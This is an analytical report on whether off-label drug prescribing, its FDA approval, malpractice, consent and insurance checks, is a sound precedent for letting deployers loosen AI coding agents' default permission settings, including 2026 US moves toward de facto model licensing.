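# Off-label prescribing as a precedent for letting deployers extend AI autonomy

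## What off-label prescribing is and why it bears on AI

Off-label prescribing means prescribing an approved medicine for a disease or age group, or at a dose or by a route, that its approval does not cover. The practice is legal in the United States and many other countries, and much of everyday medicine depends on it. Regulators decide which medicines companies may sell and for what purposes, and doctors decide for each patient whether to keep to those purposes. This combines central approval with local discretion, the freedom of the person on the spot to go beyond what a central body approved or set. Something similar is developing in artificial intelligence, where companies ship systems with cautious settings and let their customers loosen them.

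Doctors often prescribe amitriptyline, an older tricyclic antidepressant, off-label for neuropathic pain, the long-lasting pain that nerve damage causes. Suppose an American doctor prescribes it to a patient whose feet burn at night because diabetes has damaged the nerves. A company applied to sell the tablets, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them together with a document on their use. That document, FDA's *Amitriptyline Hydrochloride Tablets, USP*, lists one indication: "For the relief of symptoms of depression." FDA therefore weighed the drug's benefits against its risks in depression. The doctor decides whether the drug suits this patient's nerve pain, and at what dose, and the patient can accept or decline.

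The doctor in the example doesn't need FDA's permission to write the prescription. According to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, once a drug is approved, healthcare providers generally may prescribe it for an unapproved use when they judge that use medically appropriate for their patient. The doctor's choice is reasonable, since specialists recommend tricyclics among the first treatments to try for neuropathic pain, although the benefit is modest. The prescription isn't unusual either. *Off-label indications for antidepressants in primary care* (Wong, Motulsky and colleagues, 2017) examined prescriptions from an electronic system that records the reason for each one. A news report on the study, Healio's *PCPs tend to prescribe antidepressants despite lack of scientific backing* (2017), gives the off-label share for amitriptyline as 93%.

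### Label, indication and off-label use

Regulators use "label" to mean the approved document that states what a medicine is for, which patients it is for, the dose and the risks. Its main readers are doctors and pharmacists. An indication is a disease or condition for which a medicine is approved. The manufacturer (the company that applies for approval and sells the medicine) has to show that the medicine is safe and effective for each intended use. FDA explains that "safe" means the benefits of a particular use outweigh the potential risks, not that the medicine has no side effects.

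FDA therefore approves a drug for a specific use. Amitriptyline can cause much the same adverse drug events (harms to a patient from taking a medicine) whether the patient takes it for depression or foot pain, but the benefits differ, and FDA has assessed only the benefit for depression.

Off-label use is the use of an approved medicine for an indication, patient group, dose or route that its label does not cover. The most familiar case is prescribing a drug for a different disease. The American amitriptyline label does not extend to children, so a prescription for a depressed child is off-label even though depression is the approved indication. FDA's examples include a patient taking two tablets a day of a drug approved at one, and a patient receiving an oral solution of a drug approved as a capsule. A prescription can also depart from the label in more than one way. Eye doctors inject bevacizumab,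 a cancer drug, into the eye to treat age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, which changes both the indication and the route (Rusz, Ősz and colleagues, 2021). *Off-Label Medication*, the paper that describes this use, adds that a departure can go unnoticed because even a slight change to the approved terms makes a use off-label.

The amitriptyline label treats these uses differently. It does not mention pain as an indication, and it states explicitly that the drug is not approved for bipolar depression. It lists combining amitriptyline with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, another group of antidepressants, under contraindications, the uses to avoid, because patients who took the two together have had severe convulsions and some have died. The phrase "off-label" can cover both prescribing amitriptyline for nerve pain, which FDA has not ruled on, and adding it to a monoamine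 oxidase inhibitor, which FDA has ruled against. That difference matters whenever someone cites off-label prescribing as a model for anything else.

Off-label status also depends on the country. National regulators in Europe had approved Saroten, a brand of amitriptyline, on different terms, and in 2015 the Greek regulator asked for a common set. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Saroten and associated names*, the agency's committee on human medicines agreed in February 2017 that adults could take the drug for major depression, for neuropathic pain, and to prevent migraine and chronic tension-type headache. It also accepted the drug's use for bedwetting in children from the age of six, under conditions, but advised against it for other kinds of chronic pain. Prescribing amitriptyline for nerve pain is therefore on-label for a German doctor using Saroten but off-label for an American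 doctor. Off-label status reflects what a regulator has decided, or has not been asked to decide, and is by itself a poor guide to whether a treatment works.

Off-label prescribing is different from using an unapproved drug. Rusz and colleagues reserve the word "unlicensed" for a product that no authority has authorised in the country concerned, even if other countries have. The categories overlap a little, because some definitions also count a change in a drug's pharmaceutical form as unlicensed use, whereas FDA's example of the capsule and the oral solution falls under off-label. But the main distinction is firm. A doctor can prescribe a drug off-label only after a regulator has examined it for at least one use, checked the evidence and settled what the label must say about its risks. Much of that work still protects the patient with painful feet. For instance, the warning about suicidal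 thoughts in young people comes with an instruction to monitor patients who take antidepressants for any indication. However, the doctor can't get the dose for pain from the label.

### The parallel in AI

An AI agent is, roughly, a model that can take actions with software tools as well as produce text, though Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted in a study of how people use agents that there is no agreed definition. Coding agents are among the most widely used. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, includes agents that can edit files, run commands and call on outside services. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, common read-only commands run immediately by default, while riskier ones, such as deleting files, need the user's confirmation. The user can switch to a level called "Allow all", which lets every action run without confirmation. A company can change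 the default level for its staff or block some levels.

In this report, the developer is the company that trains an AI model and sets its default behaviour. The deployer is the organisation or person that configures and deploys the model; Anthropic uses the word "operator" in its constitution for Claude models. The user is the person who gives the system its tasks, and a programmer working alone may be both deployer and user. The default is the behaviour or permission setting that the system has before a deployer or user changes it. A deployer can also set defaults. For example, VS Code can run agents built on other companies' models, so Microsoft deploys those models and also sets a default that its own customers may change.

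"Allow all" raises the agent's autonomy, meaning how much an AI system does without a person approving or checking each step. Autonomy is distinct from ability, since changing the setting doesn't change how skilled the underlying model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an automatic result of growing capability. If so, it is reasonable to ask who should make that decision.

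Extending an AI agent's autonomy resembles off-label prescribing, though imperfectly. In both cases, a central body sets a cautious baseline, and someone closer to the work departs from it because it does not fit the task. Writers on AI regulation have discussed an "FDA for AI", and writers on medical devices have discussed off-label use of medical AI, but the comparison made here is an inference from the facts of the two cases.

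Unlike a drug label, a permission setting does not state what the product is for. The closer equivalent of a drug's indication is the "intended purpose", a term in European medical device law and the EU's AI Act for the use a provider specifies for its product. A programmer who selects "Allow all" may still be using a coding agent to write code, as its maker intended, but with less supervision. In medicine, that seems closer to prescribing a higher dose, or the same dose with fewer check-ups, than to treating a new disease.

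The maker's role also differs. Microsoft supplies "Allow all" as a menu option and warns users the first time they select it. A drug manufacturer cannot similarly add an unapproved use to the label with a caution.

AI developers can also change defaults more easily than drug manufacturers can change labels. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an earlier default under which the company's coding agent asked users to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that from August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans instead began in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic ran tests and hired outside testers before the change, but made the decision itself. A drug manufacturer that wants to alter what the FDA approved has to inform the agency and usually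 needs its permission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains. Anyone who treats a default as a kind of label therefore has to show that it carries comparable authority.

### What a sound precedent requires

Medicine combines central approval with local discretion, which could be cited as a precedent for giving deployers the same freedom over AI autonomy. The argument is that society lets doctors depart from a drug's label with acceptable results, that deployers are in a similar position with respect to an AI system's defaults, and that society can therefore let deployers depart from those defaults. To support this conclusion, the argument must also establish that certain features made the medical arrangement work, and that the same features, or others that do the same job, are present when a deployer gives an AI system more autonomy.

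Off-label prescribing fails as a precedent for AI if it has done patients more harm than good. If it has done well because of safeguards that AI lacks, its success doesn't carry over unless something else can replace those safeguards or the danger they guard against is absent. For example, an agent that works on a disposable copy of some code, with no network connection, can do little lasting damage whoever chose its settings. If the precedent fails, the case for deployers' freedom has to rest on evidence about AI, but the failure is not itself a reason to give them less freedom.

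Off-label prescribing should be used as a precedent with caution, because nobody designed the medical arrangement as a whole. Doctors chose treatments for their patients long before regulators approved medicines. Rusz and colleagues place the turning point in regulation in the 1960s, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. In the United States, the FDA came to regulate drugs as products, but according to the Congressional Research Service it has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. Doctors therefore have this discretion partly because their profession already had its own training, licences and discipline. Giving AI deployers similar discretion without similar controls may leave out what made it tolerable in medicine.

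Five features are the most likely explanation for whatever success off-label prescribing has had. First, an independent approver, which does not profit from sales, examines the drug before doctors can prescribe it off-label. Second, the doctor, an expert, decides for each patient and is accountable for the decision. Third, the manufacturer generally may not promote unapproved uses, which keeps the seller out of the decision. Fourth, a use that doctors have found promising can go into trials and, in some cases, onto the label. Fifth, the law narrows the doctor's freedom in some situations where the use is likely to harm third parties, meaning people who neither chose nor accepted it.

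The last of these matters little in the amitriptyline case, where the main risks fall on the patient who agreed to take the tablets. It can matter a great deal with a coding agent. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* warns users of a similar agent that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do. That includes deleting files and pushing code that other people rely on, and those people may never have seen the permission menu.

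## What central approval covers and what it leaves out

A manufacturer seeks approval to sell a drug for a particular use, and that use shapes the trials, the FDA's review and the label. A doctor who prescribes the drug off-label can rely on only part of this work.

### From a proposed use to a label

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American policy group, describes the steps required before a new drug can be tested on people. The manufacturer must send the FDA its study design, the results of animal tests and the lead investigator's qualifications. An institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on human volunteers, must also approve the study.

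Trials usually follow in three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper, gives typical sizes and durations. Phase 1 involves fewer than 100 people and lasts several months, and its aim is to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years, and it tests whether the drug works and what side effects it has. Phase 3 involves up to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years, and it gathers more evidence on both questions.

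The manufacturer and FDA staff agree in advance on end points, the outcomes used to judge whether the drug has worked. In an antidepressant trial, the end point is usually a change in the patient's score on a scale of depressive symptoms. Such a trial could go perfectly without showing whether the drug eases nerve pain.

The manufacturer submits the results in a new drug application, along with a proposed label and a description of how it makes the drug. FDA staff write their own assessment, sometimes after hearing from an advisory committee whose advice isn't binding. If they approve the drug, they work out the label's final wording with the manufacturer. They can also attach conditions, such as further trials or limits on distribution. To add an indication later, the manufacturer can file a supplement that builds on the evidence the agency already holds, but it still has to show that the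 drug works for the new use.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, calls this arrangement "approval regulation". The state requires a firm to run experiments on its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. The power to refuse also affects how companies behave between applications. Newer drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable manufacturer will soon need the agency's approval again and has reason to stay on good terms with it.

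### What approval certifies

FDA approval covers a drug's manufacturing process and quality control as well as the agency's judgement of benefit and risk in the labelled use. The assurance about quality applies fully to off-label use, since a patient who takes amitriptyline for nerve pain gets the same tablet as one who takes it for depression.

Even for the labelled use, approval doesn't mean that a drug is the best one available, and it can't rule out rare harms. If a drug causes a certain reaction in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance of seeing even one case is about 26%. Doctors may then first see the reaction after the drug has gone on sale, when, according to the AI Now Institute, the FDA has less power over manufacturers.

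The strength of the evidence also varies between approvals. The FDA can accept a small trial for a rare disease, where patients are hard to find. It can also accept a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of the outcome patients care about, such as longer life. In 2019, 60% of new drugs used at least one of the agency's four faster routes to approval. An off-label use supported by several good trials may therefore have stronger evidence than a labelled use approved on a surrogate end point.

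### Why sound uses stay off the label

The FDA rules on the uses that manufacturers submit. As the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, the agency considers whether a product is safe and effective according to its maker's claims, and doesn't press the maker to reach other groups of patients. When a label omits a use, the most likely reason is often that no company asked the FDA to approve it.

Cost is one reason a manufacturer may not seek approval for an additional use of a drug. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. If doctors already prescribe the drug for that use, the manufacturer has little to gain from a trial because it is already making those sales, and a failed trial could reduce them.

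Expired patents make the problem worse for old drugs. American doctors have prescribed amitriptyline since the early 1960s, and several companies now sell it cheaply. A company that paid for trials in nerve pain would share much of the reward with competitors, because pharmacists can dispense any of the equivalent tablets. Lawmakers have created some incentives to study unlabelled uses, but they rarely make trials profitable for a drug this old and cheap. A public body can sometimes start the process when no manufacturer will. In Europe, the Greek regulator requested the review that produced the common terms for amitriptyline, which now include neuropathic pain.

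Some patients are missing from labels because researchers left them out of trials. Children need their own dosing studies because their bodies handle many drugs differently, but parents and ethics boards are wary of enrolling them. Pregnant women are harder still to include because a drug may harm the fetus. In 1977 the FDA advised keeping even women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and it reversed that advice in 1993. When a label leaves out children or pregnant women, their doctors must either prescribe without a labelled dose or withhold a drug that might help.

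When the FDA approves a drug, it can order further studies or agree on them with the manufacturer, but these studies are often late. Carpenter cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that manufacturers had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments within five years. For new drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten commitments were behind schedule by the end of 2020. So labels lag behind medical knowledge even where the FDA has asked for the missing evidence.

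The evidence for off-label uses therefore varies. Some uses are well supported, but no company had a reason to submit the evidence. Others have hardly any evidence, and some have failed in trials. A doctor has to look beyond the label to tell which is which.

### Products and practice

American law gives the FDA power over what companies sell, but leaves the treatment of patients largely to the states, which license doctors, and to the courts, which hear malpractice claims. This division is partly a result of how federal drug law developed. The first federal drug law, in 1906, dealt with contents and labelling. In 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 it required them to show that the drugs were effective too. Each law placed new duties on manufacturers,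 but none set up a federal body to check what doctors prescribed.

In 1997, Congress wrote the division between product approval and medical practice into law for devices. Under section 396 of title 21 of the US Code, the food and drug statute doesn't limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The section covers only devices. Doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs off-label depends on the limits of the powers Congress gave the FDA and on the agency's long-standing position that it does not regulate medical practice.

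The Supreme Court described the same division in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). The FDA had twice refused to let a manufacturer market its bone screws for spinal surgery. The manufacturer and its consultant, the Buckman Company, then split the device into its parts and sought clearance for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA granted it, and surgeons put the screws into spines. Patients who said the screws had injured them sued Buckman under state law, arguing that it had deceived the FDA about the intended use.

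The Court rejected those claims because policing fraud against the FDA is the FDA's job. It called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the agency's mission to regulate devices without directly interfering with medicine. It worried that state lawsuits over what companies had told the agency might discourage them from seeking approval for products with likely off-label uses.

In *Buckman*, which is often cited in defence of off-label prescribing, the Court regarded the practice as a normal part of the system. But it was deciding who may sue over fraud on a regulator. It didn't find that off-label use is safe, and it didn't protect doctors from malpractice claims. The case also shows a weakness in approving products use by use. If the patients were right, the company obtained clearance for one use so that it could sell the product for another, which the FDA had refused.

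### Defaults without an outside approver

AI developers set their defaults without any such review. Anthropic's switch to automated checks in its coding agent may well rest on good evidence, but no outside body had to approve it first.

The FDA is not fully independent of industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about half of the agency's 2023 budget came from fees paid by the companies it oversees, and the AI Now Institute objects that the agency negotiates with industry over how to spend them. Still, a drug manufacturer needs the FDA's approval, while a developer can approve its AI system's default autonomy itself.

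For most of what a deployer might do with an AI agent, no independent body has examined the use and ruled on it. There are partial exceptions. The FDA reviews some AI software as medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for certain uses. Apple and Google approve apps before admitting them to their stores, although the AI Now Institute calls their processes opaque.

A deployer therefore can't tell from a cautious default alone whether the developer tested a looser setting and found it dangerous. The developer may instead have feared lawsuits, wanted to reassure new customers, or not have tested one at all. A drug label is similarly ambiguous, but since 2007 the law has required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, so a doctor can find out what the agency looked at. A deployer has to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

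### Why frontier AI is a weak fit for approval

Governments could try to fill the gap by approving AI models as they approve drugs. According to Carpenter, the regulator would need an identifiable product and an identifiable firm to hold responsible. It would have to be able to see that a firm is developing something, that the required experiments have taken place, and what the results were. It would also need a list of what can go wrong, with a probability for each item.

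Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. A molecule stays the same from patient to patient, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of people. They know to look for liver damage, and they know how to measure it and what it tends to lead to. That knowledge took a century or more to build.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) found in *An FDA for AI?* that FDA-style approval is a weak fit for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models. They name four difficulties: the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many actors share the work of building and using a model.

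A product becomes hard to define once someone modifies it. After a developer releases a model, other companies can adjust it at low cost, and Carpenter asks which of the resulting versions a regulator should count as products. Counting them all would give inspectors too many to examine properly, while counting only a few could let a dangerous version escape review. Autonomy adds to the difficulty, though this inference goes beyond Carpenter's essay. The same model behaves like a different product when one deployer lets it suggest edits and another lets it run any command on a company's servers, so good results from the first deployment are weak evidence about the second.

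The uncertainty about harm can be put more exactly. A simple model from insurance writes the total harm up to time *t* as

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. To use it, an insurer needs to know roughly how often the events happen and how their costs vary. For liver damage from a drug, researchers can estimate both. For an AI agent that deletes files it should have kept, the cost might be five minutes' work on a disposable copy or the loss of a firm's customer records. The deployer's choices largely determine which, so a regulator examining the model alone could not estimate the cost. Carpenter's deeper worry is about events that nobody has yet thought to put on the list.

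One reply is that AI testing doesn't have to resemble a drug trial. Testers can deliberately attack a model to look for failures, much as banks undergo stress tests, without needing thousands of comparable cases. Carpenter takes the point seriously but knows of no financial regulator that demands a stress test before a product's release, so someone would still have to work out which results justify refusing approval. The essay presents the current poor fit as something that better testing or a more concentrated industry could change. Carpenter and Ezell likewise conclude that better evaluation and experience with other rules could overcome some of the obstacles.

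The condition about firms looks easier to meet for developers than for deployers. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and a government can identify each of them, but far more organisations deploy those models. In medicine, as Carpenter observes, the professions and the threat of lawsuits govern how people use approved products. A licensing scheme for models would not supply equivalent controls on use, so these would still have to be built.

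### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of an FDA for algorithms dates to at least 2017. It drew wide attention at a US Senate hearing in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a new agency should license the most capable systems, and the scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's. Later, more detailed proposals differ over what the regulator should approve.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, to require approval before release because their risks can spread widely afterward. It wanted a second approval for finished applications in high-risk areas. The AI Now Institute thought the FDA's methods suited applications best. A regulator can test whether a hiring tool does its job, but it is hard to test a general model for safety and effectiveness when nobody knows the full range of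 its uses. AI Now did not go as far as endorsing a new agency.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposed a system for approving AI models based mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need authorisation before training a model above a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which it could lawfully operate. Salvador acknowledged that writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them would be among the main challenges.

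These proposals concentrate on the approval step. Neither Carpenter's essay nor the AI Now report discusses off-label prescribing, though both describe the FDA at length and point to the role of doctors after approval. The Ada Lovelace paper describes a related rule for medical software, under which a developer can agree certain changes with the FDA in advance but needs new approval for a new use. That rule binds the company selling the software, so it falls on the product side of the legal division.

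Whether a regulator approves models or applications matters a great deal for the off-label comparison, although the proposals don't spell this out. If it approved only general models, there would be no approved use for a deployer to depart from. If it approved applications, a company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would be the applicant, which puts it in the manufacturer's position and not the doctor's. Salvador's deployment card looks most like a drug label, but it would set legal conditions on deployment, and off-label prescribing depends on the label not binding the doctor in that way.

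### The American position in late 2026

The AI Now Institute described any kind of enforcement before release as "a distant prospect" in the United States in its August 2024 report. Less than two years later, the government was influencing which models companies could release, though it had not created an agency like the FDA.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies were then to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for oversight. The framework would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

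The government soon intervened in two releases. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration.

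*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, concludes that the result is licensing in practice. Commentators with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The two episodes support that reading, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate.

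Licensing of this kind still differs from drug approval, where the law sets out the evidence a manufacturer must supply and the manufacturer can formally appeal an FDA decision. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules.

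The subject of the review is different too. The order's classified test measures what a model can do in cyberattack and defence, and the restriction on GPT-5.6 determined who could have the model first. Neither is a finding that an agent is safe to run unsupervised on a company's accounts, or on anything else. A developer that clears the review still chooses its own default, and a deployer that wants to loosen that default has no regulator's label to consult.

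## Who may depart from the label and who answers for it

Doctors must qualify before they can prescribe anything, and other people can question a prescription, refuse to pay for it or sue over it. These checks apply to all prescriptions, but they matter more for off-label ones because the FDA hasn't assessed the use.

### The licence and the standard of care

American states license doctors after medical school, examinations and supervised training, and a state board can restrict or revoke the licence. *Off-Label Use*, guidance from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warns that a board may investigate a doctor if a patient comes to harm after the doctor prescribes against a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. A state may give nurse practitioners less freedom than doctors, letting them prescribe off-label only under an agreement with a supervising or collaborating doctor.

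A patient who sues for malpractice must generally prove that the doctor's treatment fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. According to The Doctors Company, the standard is what similarly trained practitioners would do, not what the manufacturer recommends. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, cites tricyclic antidepressants for neuropathic pain as an off-label use that has become the standard of care. A doctor who prescribes the tricyclic amitriptyline for this pain at a usual dose, and follows the patient up, therefore has a strong defence. It would be much harder to defend adding the drug to a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, a combination the label contraindicates.

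The label still counts as evidence in court. A court may treat it as the full list of uses considered safe, but the doctor can call an expert witness to testify that the use was safe and met the standard of care. ECRI reports that plaintiffs most often challenge doses well above the labelled one, unapproved indications, and prescriptions for types of patients not included in the trials.

Malpractice law is a limited check because it works only after harm, and the patient must suspect the drug, find a lawyer and show that the drug rather than the illness caused the injury. It also depends on doctors knowing when they are leaving the label. Often they don't, so some off-label prescribing is a mistake about what the label covers. In a 2009 survey that ECRI describes, primary care doctors and psychiatrists correctly identified the approval status of 55% of the drug uses listed, and only 60% when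 they had prescribed the drug in the past year. One drug carried a boxed warning about a listed use, yet 41% believed the FDA had approved that use.

### What the patient has to know

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to a treatment after the doctor has explained its risks, benefits and alternatives. American courts disagree about whether the doctor must also disclose that a use is off-label, but ECRI finds that most jurisdictions don't require it.

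In *Shannon v. Fusco*, Maryland's highest court held that a doctor had no duty to mention a drug's FDA status when seeking consent, because the status gives no information about the treatment itself. A man with prostate cancer had died after treatment that included a drug approved only for other cancers, and his estate argued that he would have refused the drug if he had known. The status might still matter to a claim that the treatment was negligent.

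The court's reasoning fits amitriptyline well, since the drug has the same effects on nerve pain in Germany, where that use is on-label, as in the United States, where it is off-label. But approval status does show a patient whether an independent body has checked the evidence. About half of American adults polled in 2006 believed that doctors could prescribe drugs only for labelled uses. If a doctor prescribes a drug off-label without saying so, patients who believe this will wrongly assume that an independent body has checked the evidence for that use.

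Doctors do lose consent cases over facts that bear more directly on the patient's choice. A Delaware surgeon treated the pain of a patient's broken ribs by delivering medication through a catheter, an off-label use. The catheter moved and damaged an organ. The surgeon hadn't told the patient about the usual alternatives, or that the manufacturer was paying the surgeon to promote this use and collect data on it. The award, with costs and interest, came to $5.5 million, and the state's supreme court upheld the judgment in 2014. The Doctors Company advises getting written consent that mentions the off-label use, which is more than most courts require.

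### Committees and payers

Many hospitals have a pharmacy and therapeutics committee, a group of doctors, pharmacists and others that chooses which drugs the hospital stocks and can restrict how its doctors use them. Doctors in small private practices usually have nothing similar. Hospitals have a financial reason to supervise because courts can hold them liable along with the doctor, as happened in the Delaware case. The hospital's review board had approved the surgeon's plan to study the catheter, but the hospital never looked into the payments or told the surgeon to get consent for the off-label use.

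An insurer can't forbid a prescription, but it can decline to pay for it. ECRI cites one insurer's policy that covers an off-label use if the patient has tried an approved or guideline-recommended treatment without success and either scientific evidence or a recognised compendium supports the off-label use. Compendia are drug reference works whose editors review the evidence for each use of a drug, including uses the FDA hasn't approved.

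Compendia matter most in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Congress has required federal health programmes to cover medically appropriate off-label uses of cancer drugs. Medicare decides which uses qualify by relying on a set of approved compendia (ECRI lists four) and on articles in certain journals. One of the four comes from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres. For uses outside cancer, plans under Medicare's outpatient drug benefit can generally pay only if a designated compendium supports the off-label use, even if good trials have appeared in journals.

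Payment is therefore a second check after FDA approval, controlled by different people. A compendium's editors don't have to wait for a manufacturer to apply, so they can consider a new use of an old, cheap drug even when no company would pay to add that use to the label. But they depend mainly on published studies and can't order a company to run a trial.

An insurer's refusal to pay limits off-label use more when the drug is expensive. If a cancer drug costs thousands of dollars a month, a refusal usually means the patient goes without it. But a patient can buy amitriptyline for a few dollars, whatever the insurer decides. Cheap drugs can be dangerous too, so insurers' refusals do little to protect patients from some risky uses.

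### Why the manufacturer can rely on the doctor

Drug manufacturers must warn of risks they know or should know about. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, a manufacturer meets that duty by adequately warning the doctor and doesn't have to warn each patient. A federal appeals court gave the doctrine its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). A patient can still sue a manufacturer that concealed a risk, but if the doctor ignored an adequate warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

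Courts justify the doctrine on the grounds that the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient and controls access to the drug. When those facts change, the justification weakens. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's supreme court declined to give the doctrine's full protection to manufacturers that advertise directly to patients, because they no longer leave the choice to the doctor.

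### China's statutory conditions

China's Physician Law allows off-label use under four conditions, set out in Article 29: no effective or better treatment is available, evidence-based medicine supports the use, the patient gives informed consent, and the medical institution reviews and approves it (Liang and Cai, 2025, *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*). American law deals with evidence and consent mainly through lawsuits, and does not generally require hospital approval for off-label prescriptions.

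The most direct evidence on the law's effect comes from the obstetrics department of one hospital in Lianyungang, in eastern China. Reviewers there compared prescriptions from January to June 2021, before the law, with those from the same months of 2022. The share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 8.29% to 2.51% among outpatients and from 30.00% to 9.03% among inpatients.

Liang and Cai interpret the large fall as a sign of better compliance, but they compare only two half-years in a single department, with no similar department outside the law's reach for comparison. New hospital rules, different staff or a different mix of patients could have produced some of the change. The legislature passed the law in August 2021, but it took effect on 1 March 2022, so it was not yet binding in two of the six "after" months. Practice was also much worse at a hospital in Bengbu, where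 a survey from after the law's passage found that 62.09% of off-label use in obstetrics and gynaecology lacked sufficient evidence.

Of 415 hospitals surveyed in Guizhou province, 63% required patients' consent to off-label use and 48% had an internal review procedure. Many of the hospitals without a procedure may have had nothing to review, since only 49% reported any off-label use. But among the province's 84 largest hospitals, 92% reported off-label use and 84% had a review procedure, so at least a few were prescribing off-label without one.

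Liang and Cai also found 46 relevant court judgments from 2014 to 2024, and the medical institution lost 41 of them. It lost because of weak evidence in 15 cases, faulty consent in 11 and missing internal review in three, and the other 12 judgments didn't specify the fault. Only five cases arose wholly after the law, too few to show a trend. The statute includes a condition about whether a better treatment is available, but there is little sign that anyone applies it. No judge considered it, and none of the hospital surveys asked about it.

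### What a deployer has instead

Deployers of AI agents face weaker forms of some of these checks and do not face others. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so most of what follows applies general principles of American law.

Deployers need no licence. Anyone with an account can select "Allow all" in VS Code, and no board can stop a person who has caused damage that way from selecting it again at another company. Some deployers, such as lawyers and doctors, are licensed for their own work, but those licences don't require knowledge of AI systems.

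Deployers are held to the ordinary negligence standard, which requires the precautions a reasonable person or company would have taken. This is in one way stricter than the standard for doctors, because courts have traditionally let the medical profession's custom set the standard in malpractice cases, but treat custom in other trades only as evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway, since a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A deployer who shows that most programmers switch off confirmations may therefore still lose. The standard is also harder to follow, because a deployer has to guess what a court will later think reasonable, while a doctor can look up a clinical guideline before prescribing.

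A deployer may also owe nothing to the people its agent harms, whereas a doctor owes patients a duty of care. American law generally holds companies liable for carelessly injuring strangers or damaging their property, but usually not for causing purely financial losses. Suppose a company's coding agent breaks a free software package that thousands of other firms use. Those firms might each lose a day's work and have no claim, because they have no contract with the company and none of their property was damaged.

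Contracts make deployers accountable in some cases. A deployer that promises its customers a working service has to answer to them when an agent takes the service down. The deployer is also bound by the developer's usage policy, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for violations and close the account. A drug manufacturer can't do this, since it normally doesn't see the prescription or have a contract with the doctor. But the developer loses a paying customer each time it closes an account, and it can't cut off a deployer that runs a downloaded model independently.

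Consent works when the person who takes a risk is the only one who bears it. A programmer who lets an agent act freely on their own files has accepted the risk to those files. But the programmer can't consent for colleagues whose work is in a shared repository or customers whose records are in the database, and those people usually don't know that anyone has changed a setting.

Larger companies can set up something like a hospital drug committee, such as a security team that decides which of VS Code's permission levels staff may use. A programmer working alone has no committee, much like a doctor in private practice. Unlike the programmer, the doctor still faces the licensing board and, for expensive drugs, the insurer.

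Health insurers can ask for evidence before they pay for an off-label prescription. AI agents have no real equivalent, because the deployer usually pays for the agent and no outside payer asks for evidence that it is fit for the task. A developer that charges by the amount of work the model does also earns more when the agent runs longer without stopping. Liability insurers could come to provide a similar check by asking how a company supervises its agents before agreeing to cover it.

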